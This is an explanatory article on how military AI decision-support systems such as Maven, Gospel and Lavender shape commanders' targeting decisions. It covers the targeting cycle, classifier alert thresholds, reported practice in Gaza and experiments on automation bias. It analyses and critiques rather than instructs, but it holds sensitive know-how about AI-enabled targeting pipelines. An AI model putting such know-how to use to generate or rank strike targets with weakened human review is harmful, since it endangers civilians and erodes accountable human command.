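# Human command authority and machine recommendations in military AI decision support

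## Military command, targeting and decision-support systems

A military decision-support system is software that gives a human analyses, predictions or recommendations but does not itself apply force. It may mark a shape on a satellite image as a probable missile launcher, rank several hundred possible targets by importance, or propose which aircraft should attack which building, and a person then decides. Armed forces have used such programs for decades, often for narrow calculations such as an aircraft's range. Over the past ten years they have also used machine learning, in which software derives rules from examples, to help choose what to attack, and more recently they have added large language models. Israeli target-generating systems in Gaza, the 2026 US air campaign against Iran, and the bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, on the campaign's first day have each drawn public attention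 to the practice.

The formal arrangement has stayed the same throughout. Software proposes, and a commander with legal authority approves.

### Command authority and its advisers

Command authority is the lawful power to order military action, together with the duty to answer for it. The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024) defines the power as authority that a commander "lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment". An American definition printed by NDU Press (2017), the US National Defense University's publisher, is worded almost identically. The power passes down a chain. In Australia, a 1903 statute gives command of the armed forces to their chief, who assigns parts of it to other commanders, and they may delegate further.

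Commanders remain accountable for how their subordinates use delegated authority. Under US Army doctrine from 2019, the subordinate answers to the commander, but the commander is "solely responsible and accountable" for what the subordinate does with that authority. The Australian Defence Force goes further and holds commanders accountable for everything that happens under their command, regardless of what they personally knew or did. Its model is the head of US Central Command, who testified publicly about a 2017 raid in Yemen and accepted responsibility for it. The raid resulted in the death of a serviceman, the loss of an aircraft and between four and twelve civilian casualties. This accountability is much broader than criminal guilt. An Australian court could convict a commander of a subordinate's war crime only if it found that he knew of the crime or was reckless about it, and then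 failed to act.

Commanders have never exercised this authority alone. In an American joint headquarters, an intelligence directorate sets priorities for collection and analysis, an operations directorate plans and monitors the fighting, and a senior military lawyer advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders on when forces may fire. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US manual on targeting, a commander who fears that his staff has misread a target may ask the national intelligence agencies to vet it. Their reply clarifies the risk and uncertainty, but it does not restrict his authority to attack, nor does it share or reduce the risk he takes. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), lawyers review targets from the start of the process, but the commander likewise remains responsible for targeting. NATO also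 wants formal records of the decisions and the advice behind them.

Military institutions already have settled views about advice, and these apply when the advice comes from a machine. People who think AI brings little that is new can begin their argument with those views.

### Three legal duties

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, limits what a commander may order, and three of its duties apply to every choice of target.

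The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. Civilians who take a direct part in the fighting lose their protection from attack while they do so.

Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Whether an attack is proportionate depends on the harm and advantage the commander expected beforehand, regardless of the outcome.

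Those who plan and carry out attacks must take all feasible precautions to verify targets and spare civilians, including in their choice of weapon. They must also call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

Allies broadly agree on these duties but differ on some details. When it is unclear whether an object normally used by civilians is helping the enemy, NATO presumes that it is not. The United States entered a reservation, arguing that customary law contains no such presumption and that a presumption might demand more certainty than combat allows. Anyone writing rules for how software flags a building whose use is in doubt has to choose between these two positions.

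### From decision trees to the Maven Smart System

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision-support systems back to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees. Such rule-based programs are predictable because they always give the same output for the same input, but those of the 1980s became impossible to maintain as programmers added rules. They could still save time. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Arthur Holland Michel's study for the International Committee of the Red Cross, cites an experiment published in 2003 in which one planning tool cut a sixteen-hour process to twenty minutes. Machine learning then removed the need to write every rule by hand, but users may not know why a system has produced a given answer. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to apply machine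 learning to drone footage from the Middle East, using computer vision to pick out possible militant hideouts from more video than analysts could watch. The software company Palantir developed this into the Maven Smart System, now the US military's main AI-enabled command and targeting platform. By September 2026, every US combatant command, the headquarters that run American forces by region or function, used it to analyse intelligence and operational data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*.

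Besides analysing video, Maven now combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. It can identify the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and draft a course of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. After Anthropic's language model Claude was added in late 2024, users could generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. Klare reports that the government later barred Anthropic over its refusal to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and recruited OpenAI and other companies in its place. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems. Defense One reports that his department is extending it to supply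 chains, force readiness, budgets and simulation.

### The targeting cycle and where AI enters it

The targeting cycle runs from setting aims, such as breaking an enemy's air defences, through finding and vetting targets, to striking them and assessing the results. NATO and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff both divide it into six phases with almost the same names, and staffs may work on several phases at once.

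Political leaders give direction, and the commander turns it into objectives, priorities and measures of success. NATO's governing council approves the broad categories of targets that forces may pursue. An American commander also decides in advance which targets are urgent enough to justify extra risk, and whether someone else may approve targets on the commander's behalf. Every targeting function that Klare lists for Maven comes after this guidance is set.

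Target development takes most of the labour and uses most of the AI. Analysts divide a system such as the enemy's air defences into radar sites, missile batteries and airfields, and an airfield into its runways, fuel and munitions stores. For each part, they ask how much the system depends on it, how soon its loss would have an effect, how quickly the enemy could repair it and how easily an attack could damage it. Image-recognition models now find some of the targets. Stanley says that commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now receive them in minutes, with detected targets already marked. Fusion software matches an unfamiliar radar return with a camera feed to identify an object on a road as a truck or a tank. Other programs map relations between people. According to the ICRC study, if one suspected fighter receives far more calls than any other, analysts may take that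 as evidence that he leads or coordinates the group.

The results then move through a series of lists. A possible target becomes a candidate once analysts have described it well enough. In NATO, a board of operations, intelligence and legal staff, chaired by the commander or a delegate, checks the candidate against the commander's guidance, the law and the rules of engagement. If it passes, it joins the list of valid targets or a restricted list that attaches conditions to any attack. Hospitals, schools and other protected places belong on a separate no-strike list. Units nominate the valid targets they want struck in a given period, and staff rank the nominations. There are often more nominations than the force can attack, so the Americans draw a cut line where they expect resources to run out. Targets below the line may still be attacked, but the ranking matters long before anyone approves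 a strike. Users can now have Maven generate and rank such lists.

During capabilities analysis, staff work out which weapon, and how many, would produce the desired effect on each target. They discard unlawful or unworkable options, and trained specialists estimate the harm to civilians nearby. Software is well suited to pairing weapons with targets because this is often a well-defined mathematical problem of finding the assignment with the highest chance of destroying every target at the least cost. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that any such estimate, whether produced by people or software, holds only for one pairing under particular conditions, and that a small change in the targeting can invalidate it.

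The commander approves the ranked list of targets, and in NATO the approved list is a formal order to engage. If planners could not remove the risk to civilians, they brief the commander on the options, and the commander approves or cancels the attack. Wood and colleagues note that vendors advertise language models for writing concise briefings and narrative explanations. A commander may therefore make the decision based on a machine-written summary of what other machines have found.

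In the mission planning and execution phase, units plan their missions in detail and carry them out. When a target appears or moves too late for the full process, staff run the same steps faster, usually within the current day. Soldiers call this dynamic targeting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards of rigour to it, but accept that staff may know less about such a target before they strike. Holland Michel sees decision-support systems spreading in this direction, down the chain of command and towards decisions that people must make in minutes or seconds.

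In the assessment phase, analysts establish what the attack damaged, whether the air defences still work as a system, and whether to strike again. NATO includes tracking civilian casualties in this phase. Klare writes that Maven can process the damage reports and produce a new list of targets within minutes, so one cycle leads directly into the next.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. With a decision-support system, a person must still act between the machine's choice and the use of force. Diplomats and scholars have argued for years about autonomous weapons and paid much less attention to software that advises, although Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, think such other uses of AI might prove more influential. They also distrust the word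 "support" because it implies that the software strengthens the human role, when in many reported cases the software appears to have weakened that role.

Quick approval blurs the line between decision support and autonomous weapons. Suppose three programs work in a chain, an arrangement Holland Michel describes in the ICRC study. The first identifies a vehicle as a threat, the second drafts a plan to engage it, and the third selects the weapon. An officer sees a single proposal for an artillery strike, has twenty seconds to decide, and approves it. Without the approval step, the same programs could do the targeting for an autonomous weapon. The officer's ability to refuse the strike does make a difference, but in twenty seconds she cannot examine the sensor data, rework the plan or look for an innocent explanation for the vehicle. She can only judge whether to trust the system. With an hour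 and the original images, she could use the same software and do something close to the work of a validation board.

So the central question is this: if a human still approves, what could have changed?

One view is that machine recommendations have changed very little about command authority. Commanders have always chosen among options that other people found, ranked and wrote up, and they answered for the outcome whether the advice was good or bad. But approval is one act in a long process. The analyst who doubted an identification and the lawyer who asked for more intelligence could each stop a mistake before it reached the commander. Holland Michel warns that where software joins several of these steps into one output, fewer people are in a position to catch an error, and those who remain may be unable to evaluate every part of what they see. The commander's approval would look the same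 but rest on less human judgement.

The Australian Defence Force maintains that command "depends on actions only human beings can perform, despite the advance of technology". A headquarters can assign those actions to a named officer, but whether the officer has the time, information and inclination to perform them may differ from one headquarters to the next.

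## How a recommendation shapes the decision it is meant to inform

An officer's job depends partly on whether the software provides information, a recommendation or a default. Information describes the world and leaves open what to do about it, as when the software shows that a suspected militant's phone spent the night at a certain house. If the software also proposes the house as a target, it has made a recommendation. If the house then goes onto the night's strike list unless somebody removes it, the recommendation has become a default, the outcome that follows when nobody acts. A decision is a choice by someone with the authority to order the strike or refuse it.

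Whether an output is a recommendation or a default depends more on procedure than on programming, because a headquarters can turn a recommendation into a default by dropping the requirement to check it. The boundary between information and recommendation is also thin. When image-recognition software draws a box round a vehicle and labels it a launcher, the label is a model's estimate, but it looks like a fact, and in a targeting headquarters it invites one particular response. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, dispute the common assumption that such software merely augments human decisions. Using Israel's war in Gaza as their case, they argue that it increasingly takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, steps that come before anyone asks a commander for approval.

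### Options, order and scores

A brigade commander under mortar fire might ask software for courses of action. If its designers built it to match weapons to targets, it could offer an air strike, an artillery strike and a drone strike, but not moving the brigade's troops out of range or waiting until the mortar crew leaves the apartment block it is firing from. The commander may still think of these options, but he would have to work them out himself, whereas the software supplies timings and munitions for the three strikes.

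The order of target nominations matters mainly because staff lack the time to examine them all. A staff that can examine forty of four hundred nominations will usually examine the top forty, so whoever wrote the ranking formula has largely chosen which forty. If the formula favours targets that aircraft can reach quickly, more valuable targets that take longer to reach may rank too low to be examined.

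Confidence scores are easy to misread. A score of 80 out of 100 means an 80% chance only if somebody has checked that about 80 of every 100 people with that score really are fighters. Without such a check, the score only ranks people against each other. It also covers only what the designers trained the model to predict. A high score for membership of an armed group does not show who else is in the man's house, or whether he still has the phone that the software used to identify him.

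Omissions are the hardest flaws to notice in a recommendation. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, describes how Israeli officers estimated the number of civilians in a building. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate what proportion of residents remained in each. Officers then typically assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its neighbourhood. The method depended on people having electricity and a working network, and it did not account for people crowding together for shelter in wartime. An officer who received only the final number would not have seen these weaknesses.

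Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, call the combined effect a "choice architecture". They argue that operators increasingly approve outputs when they should be questioning the underlying intelligence, and that software removes the friction that gave people room to verify and doubt. Their argument concerns how the work is arranged, while experiments on over-reliance measure how often people actually defer to a machine.

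### Where to set the alert threshold

A classifier used to identify fighters gives each person a score and flags anyone whose score is above the alert threshold. The figures in the following example are invented.

An armed group has 30,000 fighters in a territory of 1,000,000 adults. A classifier correctly flags 90% of the fighters (27,000 people) and wrongly flags 1% of the other 970,000 adults (9,700 civilians). Even with this low error rate, 26% of the 36,700 people flagged are civilians, because civilians outnumber fighters in the territory by about 32 to 1.

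Now the staff want more targets and lower the threshold. The classifier catches 95% of the fighters and wrongly flags 3% of everyone else.

| | Stricter threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 27,000 | 28,500 |
| Fighters missed | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Civilians flagged | 9,700 | 29,100 |
| Civilians as a share of those flagged | 26% | 50.5% |

The looser setting adds 1,500 fighters and 19,400 civilians to the list, or about thirteen civilians for every extra fighter. An officer who reviews the names one at a time would have trouble noticing the change, because each civilian on the list comes with some incriminating detail that led the classifier to flag him.

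The share of civilians on the list also depends on how many fighters are in the territory. If the same territory held only 10,000 fighters, the stricter setting would flag 9,000 of them and 9,900 civilians, so more than half the people on the list would be civilians. A test in one place or month may therefore be a poor guide to that share in another.

An engineer can calculate what each setting would yield, but that can't determine how many wrongly listed civilians an army should accept to list one more fighter. That is a judgement about whom the force is prepared to endanger by mistake. It belongs with the rules of engagement, and it can affect far more people than the approval of any single strike. If no commander makes this decision, someone without command authority will, perhaps the engineer who chose the factory setting or an analyst who lowers it on a day with few targets.

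The harm from a loose threshold depends on how analysts use the flags. If they investigate every flagged person thoroughly, a loose threshold mostly adds work, and may even be sensible because it misses fewer fighters. But if they treat a flag as proof that someone is a fighter, the civilians on the list become targets. The argument over Israel's systems in Gaza is largely about which of these happened.

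### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel was building software to produce targets well before the war that began in October 2023. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, the military's chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, created a division in 2019 to find targets faster, and by 2022 he was saying that it found as many in a month as the military used to find in a year. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, marks buildings and other structures, while Lavender marks people. A third program, reportedly named Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when listed people entered their homes.

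The most detailed public description of Lavender is in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), for which the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

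The army needed those names because its policy had changed. In earlier wars, the officers said, it bombed only senior commanders in their homes, and intelligence staff built each case by hand. After Hamas-led fighters killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a potential target, regardless of rank. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's names and judged 90% to be affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved the system for general use. One officer thought he added nothing except a stamp of approval. He said he spent about twenty seconds on each junior suspect to confirm that the target was a man, and a separate check on expected civilian harm followed.

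The 90% is the share of flagged people whom the checkers judged to be correctly flagged, so it corresponds to the 74% of the stricter list who were fighters in the invented example. It does not measure the share of all militants that Lavender found. If the figure is accurate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong. A random sample of several hundred is large enough to give a fair estimate, but only for the threshold and the definition of a militant in use at the time.

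According to the officers, both the score threshold and the definition of a Hamas operative changed. On days without enough targets, they attacked people with lower scores. When the army used a broader definition of an operative, Lavender's results included police officers and civil defence workers. A source who had worked with the team that trained the system said the team had labelled civil defence workers as Hamas operatives in the training data. If the people checking the sample used the same broad definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct identification.

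The twenty-second check could not have caught most of the errors that the officers described. These included flagging militants' relatives, men who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Listening for a male voice would clear a woman who had the phone, but not the militant's son or brother.

Junior people made some of the most important choices. One source said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. In retrospect he thought this was a serious decision, and he said such decisions were not made at high levels.

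This evidence has limits. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) draws on the same six officers, so it does not independently confirm their account. It adds that prewar American and Israeli estimates put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people. Lavender marked more people, 37,000, but its list also covered Islamic Jihad, so the difference is not a count of errors. Nobody has shown how many of those marked the military attacked because of Lavender. The timing is also unclear. One officer told +972 Magazine that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, so it would have ended at about the time others say the army approved Lavender for general use. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, judges that the military used these tools more for speed than for accuracy, but accepts that outsiders cannot fully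 test the claims without access to the systems.

The Israeli military rejects the account. In its first full reply, published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. A longer statement by the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024), updated in October 2026, sets out the procedure. The Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to research, and the analyst independently examines the basis for the suggestion. An authorised intelligence officer must approve any target the analyst identifies, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Neither tool may be the sole basis for identifying a target. Under these rules, the Gospel produces recommendations,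 Lavender supplies information, and neither output is a default.

The denial of prediction is hard to reconcile with footage of a 2023 lecture that +972 Magazine obtained. In the lecture, the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. His staff ranked the results and set the threshold. He did not name Lavender, and he insisted that people made the final decisions.

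The two sides may be describing different things when they discuss the role of humans. The military mostly sets out what its regulations require, while the officers describe what they and their colleagues did. Elliott (2024), cited by Nadibaidze and colleagues, tries to reconcile the accounts along these lines in *Expedient or Reckless?*. Elliott suggests that the military intended Lavender as a store of intelligence about persons of interest, but that some of its users may have treated a listing as confirmation.

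Later reporting supports something close to this. Kingsley and his colleagues interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped vet, approve or strike targets. Sixteen interviewees described databases, including Lavender, that listed suspected militants' phone numbers and home addresses. This is closer to the military's description than to +972's. But at least eight officers said that the amount of checking varied between units. Some units confirmed a man as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military denied that this was its policy and said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. If the officers are right, some units treated a Lavender listing as close to a default decision, while others used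 it as information to check.

The investigation mainly emphasizes orders. At 1 p.m. on 7 October, the military leadership gave mid-ranking officers authority to strike even the lowest-ranking fighters and to risk killing up to 20 civilians each time. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. They could sometimes risk up to five deaths, and the limit rarely reached ten. The air force worked through much of its list of vetted targets within days. Five officers said that many intelligence staff were then encouraged to propose a certain number of new targets every day. People set these rules and quotas, and even a perfectly accurate classifier would not have changed them.

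David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, had made a similar point to The National (2024) that May. If things were going wrong, he said, it was because people had the wrong rules, not because the machines were malfunctioning. The rules are the right place to look first, but they are harder to separate from the software than this suggests. A senior officer told +972 Magazine that the army did not know who Hamas's junior members were because it had not routinely tracked them before the war. An order to pursue all of them required tens of thousands of names, which the army could not have produced in weeks by building each case by hand, as it had before. The software made the order workable, but under that order people could be killed because of the software's mistakes.

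Better accuracy would help with only part of this. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, and better data would reduce such errors. Ori Schwarz, who has studied the opening weeks of the air campaign, argues instead that data tied each target to Hamas in a different way, and officers used it to build a separate story for each one. In Schwarz's view, this made mass killing look like thousands of individually justified strikes, and it could have done so even if the system had made no errors.

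### What human staffs have always done

Human staffs have always found and ranked a commander's options, and they too can slant the commander's choice, for instance by writing up their favourite with the most care. An analyst who has spent a week on a target may leave doubts out of the briefing, and the commander rarely sees the plans the staff rejected.

Human judgement can also lead to many civilian deaths. Israel's 2008–2009 campaign in Gaza killed roughly 1,400 Palestinians, about 773 of them civilians, and its 2014 campaign killed about 2,251, of whom 1,462 were civilians. An article in War on the Rocks links these tolls to stress, motives of retaliation and expansive rules of engagement, and argues that AI does not suffer from emotion or exhaustion. An officer who used Lavender similarly told +972 Magazine that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend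 two days earlier.

The casualty figures show that targeting led by people can kill many civilians. They are weak evidence that software would have killed fewer, because people can use it with the same motives and under the same expansive rules. In a statement printed by the NZ Herald, the IDF says its tools have "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". That may be true of individual strikes, but the IDF's published account includes no error rates or comparison with unaided analysts that would let an outsider check.

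Commanders also frame choices for their subordinates. Kingsley reports that on 8 October 2023 the Israeli high command allowed strikes in Gaza to endanger a combined total of up to 500 civilians a day. Officials described the limit as a precaution that would cap the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a law scholar at West Point, thought mid-ranking officers might read it as a quota to fill. The military removed the limit two days later.

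Good software could widen a commander's view. It could show the second-best plan beside the best one, give the age of each piece of evidence, and keep an analyst's objection attached to the file so that nobody further up the chain could quietly drop it. An overworked staff may skip these steps, but a program will do them every time if its designers build them in. A numerical threshold is also easier to inspect than an analyst's private sense of how much evidence is enough, because a commander can read the number, argue about it, change it and sign for it. This helps only if someone shows him the number and an estimate of how many civilians each setting would put on the list.

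Staff filtered and framed commanders' options long before machines did, and some of the alarm about these practices exaggerates how freely commanders used to choose. What is new is that one change to a classifier's threshold can alter thousands of cases overnight. A classifier also tends to repeat its mistake for everyone who fits the same pattern, such as people who have inherited a militant's phone, whereas ten analysts with different standards will make different mistakes, and a colleague may spot some of them.

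Machine recommendations have also reduced the work needed to produce a target. Building a case by hand took skilled people so long that armies reserved the effort for targets they considered important. This limited how many mistaken cases a headquarters could produce, although nobody designed it to protect civilians. One of the Israeli officers told +972 Magazine that without that limit, when staff called off an attack, they did not care and went straight to the next target, because another 36,000 were waiting.

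## How far people follow or reject machine advice

How quickly or how often an officer approves the software's recommendations doesn't show whether he trusts it too much. That depends on how often the software is right and whether he can tell when it is wrong. An officer who approves a strike in twenty seconds may trust it too much, or he may have good grounds to trust it after working with it for months.

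Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, for example by confirming a water tanker as a missile launcher because the software labelled it one. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the software gave no alert, for example by not checking a building for a clinic because the software flagged none.

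Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject good automated advice. The harm it does in war depends on the advice. An officer who wrongly rejects a recommendation to strike leaves an enemy free to fight on, but one who wrongly rejects evidence that a target is civilian may kill civilians. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after disregarding correct output from their own combat system.

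Calibrated reliance means trusting a system's advice as far as its reliability in the situation warrants. An analyst might accept a program's labels for vehicles in open desert but doubt its labels for vehicles in a crowded street.

More reliable software can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is likely because checking takes effort and rarely finds a mistake when the system is accurate.

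Suppose a program is wrong in 20 of every 100 cases. An analyst who knows this checks every case and catches 15 of the errors, so five get through. An upgrade then cuts the errors to two in 100. After weeks of finding almost nothing, she stops checking and both get through, which is still fewer than before. But if the army moves the program to a new front where it is again wrong in 20 of every 100 cases, all 20 errors will get through until she notices and starts checking again.

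### The West Point experiment

Scholars have often assumed that officers will defer to targeting software, but few have tested this assumption on military personnel. Kahn and colleagues did so in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared them with 702 members of the public from an earlier nine-country survey, chosen to match the cadets in age and university education.

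Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds with a time limit of either ten or seven seconds. In the five easier rounds they could see enough to work out the answer, but in the harder ones one of the three features was completely hidden.

In eight of the nine conditions, a supposed team member offered a recommendation after the participant answered, and the participant could then keep or change the answer. These conditions differed in whether the recommendation came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it was right or wrong, and whether the researchers described its source as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. In the ninth condition, the participant got no recommendation and could not change the answer.

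Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias using only the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants could check the advice by eye in those rounds. The percentages are easy to misread because they are shares of different things.

| Outcome | Share of which rounds | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice | All easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
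| Followed wrong AI advice, estimated by a statistical model | Easier rounds in which the AI advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice | All easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

The model's estimates are the more useful measure of automation bias, because people can make this error only when the advice is wrong. The estimates adjust for differences between the groups, such as age, sex and skill at the task. The uncertainty ranges, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, do not overlap.

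The two groups seem equally prone to algorithm aversion, but that result is doubtful. The researchers counted participants as rejecting correct advice if they did not switch to it, but participants whose first answer was already right had nothing to reject, because the AI agreed with them. The totals suggest that the count includes many such rounds. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, one would expect about 524 rounds with advice, and the analysis covers 516. The advice was right in roughly half of them, or about 260. If all 229 "rejections" were real, cadets turned down nearly nine in ten pieces of correct advice, which is hard to believe when they had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. Kahn and colleagues give a milder warning that participants who do not switch may be confident in their own answer without distrusting the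 machine.

The cadets' response to the description of the source is better evidence of calibration. They switched nearly twice as often when the source was described as extensively tested, and whether it was a person or an algorithm made little difference. The matched public sample hardly distinguished between tested and untested sources.

It is less clear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching on AI and high-stakes decisions may have helped, but they do not claim to have proved it. The cadets knew more about AI and doubted it more. On balance they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed. They were also much better at the practice task, in which the public identified only 52% of the aircraft correctly, little better than guessing. Yet in the model, being a cadet predicted whether someone would follow wrong advice, while AI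 background, beliefs about AI and practice scores did not. The difference could reflect training or the kind of person who enters a military academy.

None of the cadets was a serving commander. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. They defend the comparison by arguing that identifying an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology and that the average person still knows little about AI. They could not test errors of omission, because participants never had a chance to notice something the system had failed to flag.

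Two further features of the design may have made automation bias look rarer than it would be in a headquarters. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a targeting officer usually sees the machine's proposal first and may never form his own view. The survey also took a median of twelve minutes, too short for anyone to develop the habit of trust that makes an accurate system risky.

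### Does knowing more about AI help?

The public sample came from Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They gave the same task to about 9,000 adults in the nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to be overconfident, and people who knew a lot to be sensible. Psychologists have found a similar pattern, the Dunning–Kruger effect, among beginners in other fields.

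For people with the least AI knowledge, familiarity and experience, the estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20%. It peaked at 25% among people with more background, then fell to 16% among those with the most.

If the pattern holds, a one-day course could teach a sceptical officer just enough to make him overconfident, which complicates the case for training. But the study compared different people at one point in time and did not follow anyone as they learned. The 16% also describes a rare group, since only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI completely correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 West Point cadets.

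Switching is also an imperfect measure of automation bias because it includes switching to the right answer. The most knowledgeable respondents may have switched less because they spotted bad advice, or because they rejected good advice too. The West Point analysis avoids this problem by separating right advice from wrong.

When sources were well tested, respondents changed their answers most often on the advice of a human analyst, but when sources were still in testing, they did so more often on the advice of an algorithm. They also relied more on advice when the task was hard, and less if they had done well during practice. Some of this is consistent with calibrated reliance, since people who are struggling have more reason to take help.

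### Tests with officers and soldiers

More senior officers also trust some systems more than others, at least in a survey. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko surveyed officers in October 2023 at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate many future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology used by the US Army in a fictional war against an equal adversary, and rated each from strong distrust to strong trust. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the technology's precision, its autonomy, the civilian deaths it caused and who regulated it.

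On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for moderately precise ones. It was 0.68 when people kept some control over the machine and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Trust fell to 0.47 when civilian deaths were highest. Regulation, especially international regulation, raised trust. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, however good it was.

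These are opinions about described technologies, and no officer had to accept or reject a real recommendation. Officers' opinions of a system may also be a poor guide to what they will authorise. An earlier article by Lushenko (2023), *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, argues that officers can approve the use of these technologies without trusting them.

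The largest study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, came closer to real targeting. It used a replica of an AI decision-support system for military targeting in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from software. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

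This result counts against the view that soldiers naturally approve whatever a computer proposes. But it comes from one study, as Shereshevsky stresses, and participants knew that nobody would die. Also, preferring a human analyst's word is a mistake only if the software is at least as reliable as the analyst. Without knowing that, we cannot tell whether the extra detail made participants better calibrated or just more willing to strike.

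Officers can check some kinds of supporting detail more easily than others. Participants in the study's second experiment saw three pieces of source data with each scenario, according to a reader's comment on Schneier's blog post about the study, *AI for Military Support* (2026). An officer can weigh source data and, if it includes the age of a phone record, ask for a newer one. A fluent paragraph from a language model is harder to test. *AI for Military Decision Making* (2026), from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, warns that such models can invent justifications and make users more likely to accept wrong recommendations. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations encouraged misplaced trust when they were too simple or took too much effort to follow.

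The same comment lists influences on strike approval that have little to do with software. Men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes.

People may ignore a machine altogether when they can see the target themselves. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 Australian officer cadets to act as gunners on a remotely controlled weapon. Each cadet watched twelve clips, each about twenty seconds long, in which a stranger approached friendly troops, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels like those image-recognition software produces, and some of those labels were wrong.

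Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions. In one series of clips, the cadets made more wrong decisions when the stranger held a camera, where the error was to shoot him, than when he held a rifle. Their decisions had room to improve, but correct labels did not measurably improve them. Dobos and colleagues had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to disregard every label. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

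The result applies more to a gunner with a camera than to a commander. An officer approving a list of suspected militants cannot tell by sight whether a man belongs to an armed group. The officer can rely only on intelligence, much of which software may have produced.

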